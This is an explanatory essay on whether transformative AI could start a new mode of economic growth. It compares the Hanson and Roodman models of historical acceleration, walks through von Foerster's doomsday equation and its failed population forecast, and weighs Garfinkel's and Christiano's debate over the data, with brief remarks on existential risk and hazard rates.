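# Transformative AI as a new mode of economic growth, and what that implies for existential risk

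## Economic growth, past revolutions and existential risk: the background

Economic growth is a rise in the amount people produce. For most of history it was so slow that nobody living through it would have noticed. It sped up greatly after people took up farming, roughly 10,000 years ago, and again after they took up industry, a little over 200 years ago. Some economists and forecasters now think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will bring a similar change, but more quickly. Some researchers also think advanced AI could cause human extinction.

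Viewing AI as the next industrial revolution can be reassuring, because humanity survived the first one and living standards in advanced economies have since risen about twentyfold, according to *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024). The comparison can also be alarming, because earlier societies had generations to adjust and there are only two past transitions to learn from.

### Growth rates and doubling times

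Economists measure the size of an economy by the value of the goods and services it produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. This value is called gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and world product for the whole world, though much of the literature uses "gross world product" (GWP). The growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year.

Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the last. A growth rate is therefore easier to grasp as a doubling time, the number of years an economy takes to double if the rate holds. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a decimal, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

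| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The world economy now grows at about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it about every 23 years. After a hundred years at that rate, it would be 19 times as large. At 30% a year, the same increase would take about eleven years.

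### Total output and output per person

An economy can grow because it has more people or because each person produces more. The growth rate of total output is approximately the growth rate of population plus that of output per person. If population grows by 1% a year and output per person by 2%, total output grows by about 3%.

Before industrialization, nearly all economic growth took the form of population growth. Korinek attributes this to the scarcity of land, whose fixed supply limited how many people there could be. In *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, an essay of November 2026, the economist Basil Halperin explains that when wages rose, more babies survived, the population grew, and wages fell back to subsistence. Total output therefore grew slowly, while output per person grew almost not at all. By Halperin's figures, incomes only about doubled between the time of Jesus and that of our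 great-great-great-grandparents.

In the industrial era, machines and technology accumulated faster than workers did, so labour became scarce and wages rose. Korinek suggests that AI would end this scarcity, because firms could build more workers. The economy could again multiply its labour, as it did in the farming era, but the new workers would be machines, which population statistics do not count. Measured output per person is total output divided by the number of humans, so it could rise enormously and still be a poor guide to what most people receive.

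### Foraging, farming, industry

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), divides the history of economic growth into three eras in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. Growth in the foraging era was probably extremely slow and perhaps chaotic. It was probably faster after agriculture developed, though still very slow by modern standards. The industrial era has been by far the shortest and has had by far the fastest growth.

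Rough numbers exist for all three. Halperin's chart of world product starts a million years ago, with doubling times of around 100,000 years. For later periods, Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a study for Open Philanthropy, draws on a data series that his colleague David Roodman used. In that series, annual growth in world product first passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE (a doubling time of about 2,300 years), 0.3% in 1400 (about 230 years) and 3% shortly after 1900 (about 23 years). The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the next took about five hundred.

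These early figures for world product are reconstructions that mostly track estimates of population. The economist J. Bradford DeLong made one of the few attempts to cover the whole span, combining other scholars' estimates of population and income per person, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review for the book *What We Owe the Future*. In *The World Economy*, Angus Maddison (2003) treats population as the best evidence for the centuries before 1820 because growth until then was "largely extensive", meaning that it came from more people rather than richer ones.

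### Which past to extrapolate

Halperin describes forecasting growth as a choice between two anchors, or starting points for a guess about the future. The first is the last 150 years, in which output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady 2% a year. Electricity, cars, computers and the web all arrived in that period, and none of them changed the growth rate for long. The second is the longer span of history, in which the doubling time of world output has shrunk repeatedly. The recent record suggests that AI will be one more invention that keeps growth at 2%, but a further speed-up would have precedent in the longer record.

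The steady 2% growth rate and the shrinking doubling times conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The 2% is growth per person in one rich country. The doubling times describe total world output, which also reflects population growth and catch-up by poorer countries. Halperin gives the modern doubling time of world output as about 35 years, which matches growth of 2% a year. At the roughly 3% that Davidson reports, it would be about 23 years.

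Davidson finds that growth in output per person also sped up over the last few centuries in the United States, England and France, so population growth explains only part of the acceleration. He also finds that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Whichever measure is used, the dispute is over whether this steady growth is permanent in a modern economy or a pause in a longer acceleration.

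Davidson gives weight to both the recent and the long growth records. He relies more on the recent record for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more on the long record the further ahead he looks. The economist Robin Hanson instead reads the long record as a sequence of distinct growth modes, each with its own roughly constant growth rate.

### What "transformative" and "explosive" mean

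Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution." He wanted a term that described the effects of AI systems and left open what they would be like inside. Such systems need not be conscious or match humans at everything.

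Because that left much to judgement, he added a list of things that would probably qualify:

- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology which then drives such a transition
- AI that could do, unaided and at a cost similar to human pay, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages (as of 2016)
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition

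Readers tended to underestimate the scale of change in the definition of transformative AI. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) blamed popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. In his charts, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

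Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy when she wrote her forecasts, put a number on how much transformative AI could speed up growth. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she said that growth had been roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution and roughly 1% after it, a tenfold acceleration. Another tenfold acceleration from today's 2 to 3% would mean growth of 20 to 30% a year. Her test is whether AI systems could cause such an acceleration if their makers sold them freely wherever they were profitable, so a government that kept them for military use might have transformative AI without any change in growth. The size of the historical jump also depends on the data. In the series that Davidson uses, world product was already growing at 0.3% a year in 1400.

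Both definitions require transformative AI to matter at least as much as the Industrial Revolution, so the claim that it will is true by definition. The open questions are whether anyone will build such AI, and when. The definitions differ on AI that remakes civilisation without raising output, as a technology of surveillance or war could. Karnofsky's definition includes it, but Cotra's does not. This difference affects what growth forecasts can show. Davidson reasons that if economists could be sure of 3% growth until 2100, they could rule out transformative AI this century. That follows if the term means AI that drives growth to 20 or 30%, but not if it has Karnofsky's broader meaning.

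Some later definitions of transformative AI require less than Karnofsky's, and others require more. Erik Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal require only productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average (reported in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes Karnofsky's wording but requires AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, which is far more than Karnofsky required.

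Explosive growth is a narrower idea and easier to check. Davidson defines it as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and he also thought stagnation highly plausible.

### Existential risk and the hazard rate

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity could survive but lose its prospects under a permanent worldwide tyranny, for example. A depression or a collapse in wages, however severe, would not qualify by itself, because people could recover from it.

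The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before. A constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds up to a little under a 10% chance of catastrophe over a century, and a constant 1% a year adds up to about 63%.

The effect of faster growth on existential risk depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from particular inventions that the world will make on the way to being 19 times richer, faster growth concentrates the same total risk in fewer years. For example, a 10% risk spread over a century at 3% growth would occur in about eleven years at 30% growth, and the yearly hazard would be about nine times as high. If the danger instead comes with the passing of time, as with asteroid strikes, faster growth lowers the total risk the world faces before it becomes 19 times richer, because it is exposed for eleven years instead of a hundred.

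### The comparison in current use

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame." They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now. Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios, which printed the full text in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

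The signatories named only one risk, large-scale job displacement, and did not mention extinction. This is typical of comparisons with the Industrial Revolution, which bring to mind displaced workers, unequal gains and institutions that lag behind. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats risk as a separate lens from the one that likens AI to the Industrial Revolution. However, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, includes both "safety risks" and economic growth among its nine challenges.

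The comparison settles little, because both sides of the public argument over the statement used the same history to support opposite advice. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied that he was glad nobody had decided to steer the development of the steam engine. He takes from the Industrial Revolution that governments should leave a new technology alone. Korinek, who was on leave at the AI company Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI may give them only a few years. He concludes that a faster technology will not leave time to learn by trial and error. Neither reply includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

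### Speed, danger and acceptable risk

How fast the economy will grow, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much risk is worth accepting are separate questions. Someone who expects growth of 30% a year might think a catastrophe is unlikely because people will keep control of the machines that produce the growth. It is also consistent to expect growth to stay near 3% and still fear a catastrophe, since an AI-designed weapon could cause one without an economic boom.

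Two people who agreed on both forecasts could still disagree about what to do, because they might value survival differently. Suppose they both expect AI to make everyone several times richer and put the chance of extinction at 1%. One would go ahead for the gains, which might include cures for diseases that are killing people now. The other would refuse because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. The economist Charles Jones has modelled this trade-off, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists his work among the studies that treat risk as part of the decision to grow.

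## Two models of history that predict another acceleration

Two models fit the long record of economic growth. Growth may have accelerated continuously because a larger economy grows faster, as Roodman (2020) models in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Or the world may have passed through a few separate growth modes, each with its own steady rate, as Hanson (1998) models in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, leaves both possibilities open. If extrapolated, both models predict growth far above 30% a year, probably within this century. They differ in how suddenly the acceleration would start and what AI would have to do to start it.

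### Hanson's data

Hanson's paper exists in several versions with different forecasts. In the version of 3 May 2000, he fits curves to 54 estimates of world product covering the period from two million years ago to 2000.

Most of these estimates are based on population. Hanson took them from DeLong (1998), who inferred early output per person from how fast the population was growing, since better-fed populations grew faster. Roodman objects that DeLong measured this relation in data from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, when incomes were rising above subsistence, and then applied it to earlier periods when they were not.

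For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced DeLong's population figures with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. The second estimate looks doubtful because, as Roodman noticed, multiplying the inhabited area by the population density behind it gives 9.65 million. That would exceed the roughly four million people alive in 10,000 BCE, leaving no steady growth among hunters to fit a curve to.

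DeLong also multiplied the increase in output per person since 1800 by four, a figure he chose "somewhat arbitrarily", because about three-quarters of modern spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800. Hanson kept this adjustment, so world product in his data grew 37-fold during the twentieth century. If a factor of two from the adjustment belongs to that century, the unadjusted increase is about 19-fold, or the familiar 3% a year. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also improved before 1800 and nobody has measured by how much.

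### Adding growth modes together

A growth mode in Hanson's model is a quantity that doubles at fixed intervals. The simplest way to combine modes is to add them. The slow mode is much larger at first, so the total grows at the slow rate. The faster mode starts tiny but eventually overtakes the slow one, after which the total grows at the faster rate.

Four modes added in this way fit the data with an average error of 1.8%. The hunting mode doubles every 230,000 years, the farming mode every 860 and the industry mode every 15. The fourth mode falls between farming and industry, doubles every 58 years and leads from 1730 to 1903. Hanson cannot say what it is. It seems to be included only because the change from farming to industry was slow, and simply adding modes together cannot produce a slow change.

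He therefore prefers a formula with an adjustable changeover. For an old mode of size x and a new one of size y, world product is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the simple sum. When a is very large, the result is the larger of the two modes, and growth switches abruptly from one rate to the other. When a is close to zero, the changeover is very slow. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, or in this case, one way of making a living can replace another. The new mode mostly displaces the old when a is above 1, and the two complement each other when a is below 1.

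Three modes joined by this formula fit slightly better than four modes added together, with an average error of 1.7% and the same number of adjustable parameters.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | World product multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 | about 480 |
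| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 | about 190 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144 | over 590 by 2000 |

The brain-size row stands in for growth before there was a human economy. Hanson combined two fossil trends. The body mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. He admits that this is not obviously growth in world product, but one of the three speed-ups behind his forecast depends on it.

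### Why farming came sharply and industry gradually

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. Hanson attributes this to competition for land and labour. Land planted with wheat was no longer good for hunting, and people working the fields had less time to hunt. For the change from farming to industry, a is only 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farms adopted industrial techniques, so the two economies grew together.

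Here, a transition is "sharp" or "gradual" depending on how many of the new mode's doubling times it takes. The growth rate of the combined economy is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). Farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in fewer than three farming doubling times, or about 2,400 years. Industry's weight takes about 68 industrial doubling times to do the same, or roughly 430 years, so its arrival counts as more gradual even though it took fewer years.

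In this slow changeover, industry's weight was 10% in about 1806, reached 50% in 2020 and will not reach 90% until about 2230. Growth should therefore still be rising towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson later repeated this claim in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. The formula gives growth of nearly 6% a year by 2026, but the measured rate is about 3%, and allowing for new goods closes only a small part of the gap.

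The changeover may also look gradual partly because it is measured by adding up countries. Britain industrialized long before Japan, and Japan long before China, so the world total would rise gradually even if each country had changed quickly.

### Carrying the sequence forward

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that its speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones. The growth rate doubled 7.3 times in the shift to hunting, 7.9 times in the shift to farming and 7.2 times in the shift to industry. Another speed-up the size of the industrial one would multiply the growth rate by about 147, cutting the economy's doubling time from 6.3 years to a little over two weeks. Using either of the other two speed-ups gives a doubling time of about one to two weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year and grows to about 67 million times its original size.

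The simple sum gives a much wider range, as this table of implied doubling times shows.

| Past speed-up applied to industry | CES version | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size to hunting | 2.1 weeks | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 1.3 weeks | 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 2.3 weeks | 1 year or 4 years |

The last row has two figures in the right-hand column because the unexplained 58-year mode splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller speed-ups. If these count as one speed-up, from 860 years to 15, the next doubling time is about three months. Nearly all of the difference between Hanson's two versions comes from how many steps this transition had.

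Every forecast in the CES column also depends on a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy has never doubled that fast. If the industrial mode has already settled at the doubling time of about 23 years in Davidson's figures, growth sped up by a factor of only 40 between farming and industry. The same method then puts the next doubling time between five weeks and seven months, which is still far beyond explosive growth. The method predicts extraordinarily fast growth on any of these assumptions, but the narrow range of "one to two weeks" depends on a growth rate that nobody has observed.

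Hanson's forecast changed as he revised the work. Hanson (1998), in a June message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a doubling time of one month to four years and expected the acceleration within about 50 years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, he describes a doubling time in days but writes that the record only "weakly suggests" it.

His dates are less precise than his growth rates. He estimates the dates from how much world product grew under each earlier mode before the next one took over. In the CES version, the hunting and farming modes imply that a successor to industry should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, a forecast that had already failed when he made it. Measuring each mode's growth slightly differently moves the dates to 2067 and 2075. The simple sum version gives 1963, 2032 and 2066.

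Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. The simple sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold, very close to the 37-fold increase in his series. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold. Its industrial doubling time was almost right, at 6.4 years, but it put the midpoint of the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. He concludes that forecasts of timing are less reliable than forecasts of growth rates.

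By 1900 industry was well under way, so this test shows only that the model can follow a mode that has already appeared. A forecaster in the farming era would have needed to foresee a new one. That forecaster would have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by the two earlier speed-ups, 152 and 246, and predicted a new doubling time of four to six years. This is close to the fitted 6.3 years, but more than twice as fast as the industrial economy has ever grown.

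### Where a faster mode could come from

If faster growth was possible all along, something must have kept earlier economies from achieving it. Hanson's simplest explanation is scale. A growth mode may need a minimum population, density or level of technology before it can work. In another version of this explanation, people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new mode, so they are more likely to find one.

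A new mode would exist for a long time before it showed up in world statistics. Hanson looked for activities that were growing at the industrial rate before industry dominated the economy, and found some in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, a time when world product took around a century to double. He cautiously suggests that the real novelty of the industrial era was the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

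Once the new mode is large enough to matter, the change is abrupt. Hanson gives an example in which the new mode has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, with a starting date chosen only for illustration. The new mode raises the world growth rate by less than 0.4% of its usual value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before. On these assumptions, people watching annual growth figures would have about a year's notice.

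### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

The model of continuous acceleration began with the study of population growth. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a bottle. The three thought that human populations might instead grow faster as they get larger, because people who can communicate form coalitions against nature, and larger coalitions work better.

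Their equation, in the general form that Roodman uses, is

growth rate = s · y^B

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant, while if B is 1, a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

For any B above zero, y reaches infinity at a finite date. The proof takes a few lines:

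1. Call the growth rate g. When y grows at rate g, y^B grows at rate B·g.
2. Since g is just s times y^B, g also grows at rate B·g. Its increase per year is therefore B·g².
3. The quantity 1/g then changes by −(B·g²)/g² per year, which is simply −B. It falls by the same amount every year.
4. Starting from 1/g₀, where g₀ is today's growth rate, it reaches zero after 1/(B·g₀) years. At that moment g is infinite, and so is y.

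If B is 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for world product, and growth starts at 3% a year, the reciprocal of the growth rate starts at 1/g₀ = 33.3, falls by 0.55 a year, and reaches zero after about 61 years.

| Growth rate | Years from now | Size of economy (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 |
| 6% | 30 | 3.5 |
| 12% | 45 | 12 |
| 30% | 55 | 66 |
| 100% | 59 | about 590 |
| infinite | 61 | infinite |

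In this model, the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes 3.5 times as large. Starting from 3% growth, output becomes infinite after 61 years. Growth takes half that time to reach 6%, and it passes the threshold for explosive growth only six years before that point. If growth stayed at 3% instead, the economy would be about six times as large after 61 years.

For population, von Foerster and colleagues found a B of almost exactly 1, which means that each doubling takes about half the time remaining until population becomes infinite. Their formula matched the 24 estimates with a typical error of 7%, and it gave an infinite population at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. They noted that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backward, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

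### After 13 November 2026

A 1960 formula predicted that world population would become infinite on a date that passed three weeks ago. The population is about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The formula predicted that figure for about 2004, and 179 billion for one year before the population became infinite.

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the margin of error was five and a half years either way. That margin runs until 2032, but we can already reject the prediction because population growth has been slowing for decades. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, points out that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

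Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population either. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks its real subject is how a society might regulate itself. Von Foerster and his coauthors did call for a control mechanism in 1960, a "peoplo-stat", that would bring the average family down to a little over two children. Births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

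The failure refutes the extrapolation of population. It also shows that a curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. This one had matched nearly 2,000 years of data, yet it began to fail within a decade of publication, and the error took much longer to show in the population total. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, population was still above the formula's prediction. By then the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century.

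The slowdown in population growth does not refute the claim that growth sped up with size until the middle of the twentieth century. It also does not settle what output will do, because people began having fewer children as they grew richer, while output kept growing. Anyone who uses the same equation to project output still has to explain why output growth would not slow as population growth did.

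### The feedback loop under the curve

That explanation has to come from economics, and the economist Michael Kremer supplied much of it in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and near subsistence, more food allows the population to grow further. Kremer fitted an equation for this feedback loop to population estimates that reach back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22 using data up to 1960.

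The loop accelerates because everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a plough. Roodman gives an example with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. Each input starts at 1, as does output. Suppose one generation invests enough to raise every input to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it can add 4 to each input instead of 1. That raises every input to 6 and output to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation, ninefold in the second and, if the pattern continues, 49-fold in the third.

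Standard growth theory rules out this result by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates that nothing in the economy can alter, and growth settles to a steady pace. Roodman lets output feed back into all the inputs, including technology, and finds that the economy almost always explodes or decays rather than growing steadily.

From this, Roodman argues that theory explains acceleration more easily than it explains the steady growth of the last century or so. That goes a little too far, since the economist Charles Jones has proposed an explanation for steady growth, in which a steadily growing population supplies the extra researchers needed as ideas become harder to find. Roodman replies that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in growth per person. But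 ideas cross borders, so the relevant measure is the number of people doing research worldwide, not the American population.

### What randomness adds

A smooth curve has no room for the Black Death. Roodman's model, dated June 2020 and posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, adds a term for wear and decay and a random shock at every moment. Informally,

growth rate = s · y^B + δ + shock

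where δ is the decay. A shock does not simply move the economy off the curve for a while. Growth depends on size, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its growth afterwards, and a lucky invention speeds it up for good.

The shocks also make Roodman's model testable, because it specifies how large the errors should be and how they should be distributed. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel's essay disputing how much the early data can support, notes that any curve fits if a modeller can attribute every mismatch to unexplained error.

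Roodman also used the model to simulate thousands of alternative histories, all starting from the world product of 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. In a sample of twenty, one reached infinite world product by 3000 BCE, while others had not reached it by 5000 CE. Actual world product mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

The explosion is almost certain in Roodman's model, even though he had hoped that adding randomness would make it only possible. Starting from the world product of 2019, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. These figures don't account for the chance that the model's equation is wrong or stops holding, as it did for population.

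The median date changes fairly little when the oldest data change. It ranges only from 2043 to 2050 under different assumptions about the size of the ancient economy. Including estimates back to a million years ago gives 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the data after 1950 are for every tenth year or every year.

The predicted date is much more sensitive to recent data. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's median date for the explosion was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moved it to 2047, so the predicted explosion was 28 years away in 2019, compared with 31 years away in 2000.

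The reason is that the model calculates today's growth from the size of the economy instead of using the measured rate. By the formula 1/(B·g₀), the economy would reach infinity 28 years after 2019 only if growth in 2019 were about 6.5%. Actual growth was roughly half that, which is why the simple calculation from 3% gave 61 years. Someone who accepts Roodman's B but starts from measured growth should expect the explosion in the 2080s.

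The model's errors also follow a pattern. When Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data to predict the next value, actual world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th. Since 1960, growth has been slower than predicted. Separate growth modes would produce this kind of burst of unexpectedly fast growth followed by a long steady stretch, so Roodman's own test gives some support to Hanson.

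The best continuous curve Hanson could fit reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, versus less than 2% for his growth modes. But his formulas have eight adjustable parameters, compared with three for a curve of von Foerster's type, so his should fit better whichever view of history is right.

### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, and treats the prediction as a sign that the model omits something that will matter as growth speeds up. For example, new ideas take time to spread, but in the equation they spread instantly. Adding this delay removes the infinity, but the predicted economy is still enormous.

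Natural resources could change the outcome more. In one simulation, Roodman added a slowly renewing stock of resources that production uses up. The take-off came about a thousand years sooner because the slowly growing stock increased production. Then the booming economy exhausted the resources, and output fell to almost nothing.

He hopes that this is unrealistic, partly because the people in the model never change their behaviour as the resources run out. The crash also depends on his including depletion in the equations, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a crash is. But it does show that a model can reproduce past acceleration without implying endless growth.

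He concludes that the human project may be "intrinsically unstable", with output liable to soar, collapse, or do one after the other. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of a new growth explosion, but he also lists a collapse triggered by AI among the possible disasters, alongside nuclear winter and pandemics. His conclusion widens the range of futures worth considering, but it does not supply a hazard rate, because the data contain no record of how often civilizations of this size destroy themselves.

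### What AI would have to be

In Hanson's model, AI would have to be a new sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy and keeps its speed once it is large. The last condition is hard to meet. Hanson observes that nearly all the things that once grew faster than the world economy slowed down as they became a larger part of it. As a possible source of sustained growth, he points to computer hardware, which in 2000 had been doubling every one to two years for decades, and to forecasts that computers would replace most human labour. Evidence for his model would appear first inside the sector, as output that doubles every few weeks or months with less and less help from the rest of the economy.

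In models in the tradition of Kremer and Roodman, AI would have to restore an old feedback loop for growth to accelerate again. Davidson describes the loop as more ideas leading to more output, which supports more people, who produce more ideas. He dates the break to about 1880, when richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. AI systems that could do research would close the loop again, because more output would pay for more of them. This would not require a separate AI sector or a new way of producing things. The world growth rate would rise with the size of the economy, slowly at first, as it did before 1880.

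For the same reason, the year 2047 is not a usable forecast of when such AI will arrive. Roodman's equation assumes the loop never broke. It may describe how growth would behave once machines took over the role that extra people used to play, but it includes no information about when anyone will build those machines.

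## Objections to using the Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Hanson and Roodman disagree about the pattern of past growth, but both must assume that an event like the Industrial Revolution can happen again. Some critics think the early data are too poor to reveal any pattern. Others accept the data but argue that the size of the jump in growth is misleading, or that later inventions as important as electricity and the computer did not cause another jump. Even with good data, there are very few cases to learn from.

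### Poor data before 1500

Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020) tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which holds that the world economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. In Roodman's growth equation, that means a B of about 1.

Garfinkel found very little support for the hypothesis. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, which cover most of the farming era, come from a single speculative paragraph in a book decades older than Kremer's paper. He also examined archaeological datasets, including counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which give a rough idea of how many people lived in a region at a given time. These show bursts of growth in particular regions, which the archaeologists usually link to the start of intensive farming there.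 He judged the best datasets to be at least weakly in tension with the hypothesis.

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population estimates up to 1700 and found a plausible range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean a constant growth rate, so the result does not establish that growth accelerated before industrialization. He gave it little weight either way because the population estimates are so unreliable.

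Garfinkel leans towards the view that growth broke from its earlier pattern only once, around industrialization. Earlier economies got nearly all their energy from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them. Goods and news travelled no faster than wind or animals could carry them, and organized research hardly existed. Garfinkel suspects that such barriers held growth down and that it surged once they were gone, much as it has in modern countries that got rid of bad institutions. On this view, a growth curve fitted to data from both sides of the break is a poor guide to the future, because there may be no second set of barriers to remove.

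Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects growth to accelerate again eventually, accepted in his reply that the population data from the year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low and population only doubled by 1700, the same rate gives an earlier increase of about a hundredfold, which is believable, so the evidence of acceleration disappears.

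Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, partly because separate growth modes need more adjustable parameters. Three steady modes also fit badly with the period after 1500, which has the best data, because the world's growth rate climbed over several centuries. He added that people take separate modes seriously mainly because historians talk about revolutions, and that such talk relies on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts in the population figures. A crude plot in AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) puts industrialization almost exactly on the earlier trend, but the plot also depends on estimates of ancient output.

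Garfinkel answered that a single transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same in the data after 1500. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, a one-off event, also probably caused much of the rise in population in that period. He seems right that data from these centuries cannot show which view is correct. If so, the choice between the two depends mostly on whether one trusts simple equations or historians' accounts more, and neither man claimed to be sure.

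Roodman thought Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Output becomes infinite for any B above 0, including Roodman's estimate of 0.55, so evidence against a B of 1 is not evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel called this criticism "completely valid". Garfinkel's range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes values such as 0.4, at which output would still become infinite.

Roodman also conceded that growth may come in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all behind us. But he denied that episodic growth implies a calmer future. Hanson used separate growth modes to forecast an economy that doubles in days or weeks, and Roodman noted that by the same logic another revolution could follow within days and bring doubling times of seconds. Garfinkel partly agreed, putting the chance of at least one more jump in the growth rate above 50% if it has already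 jumped twice in human history.

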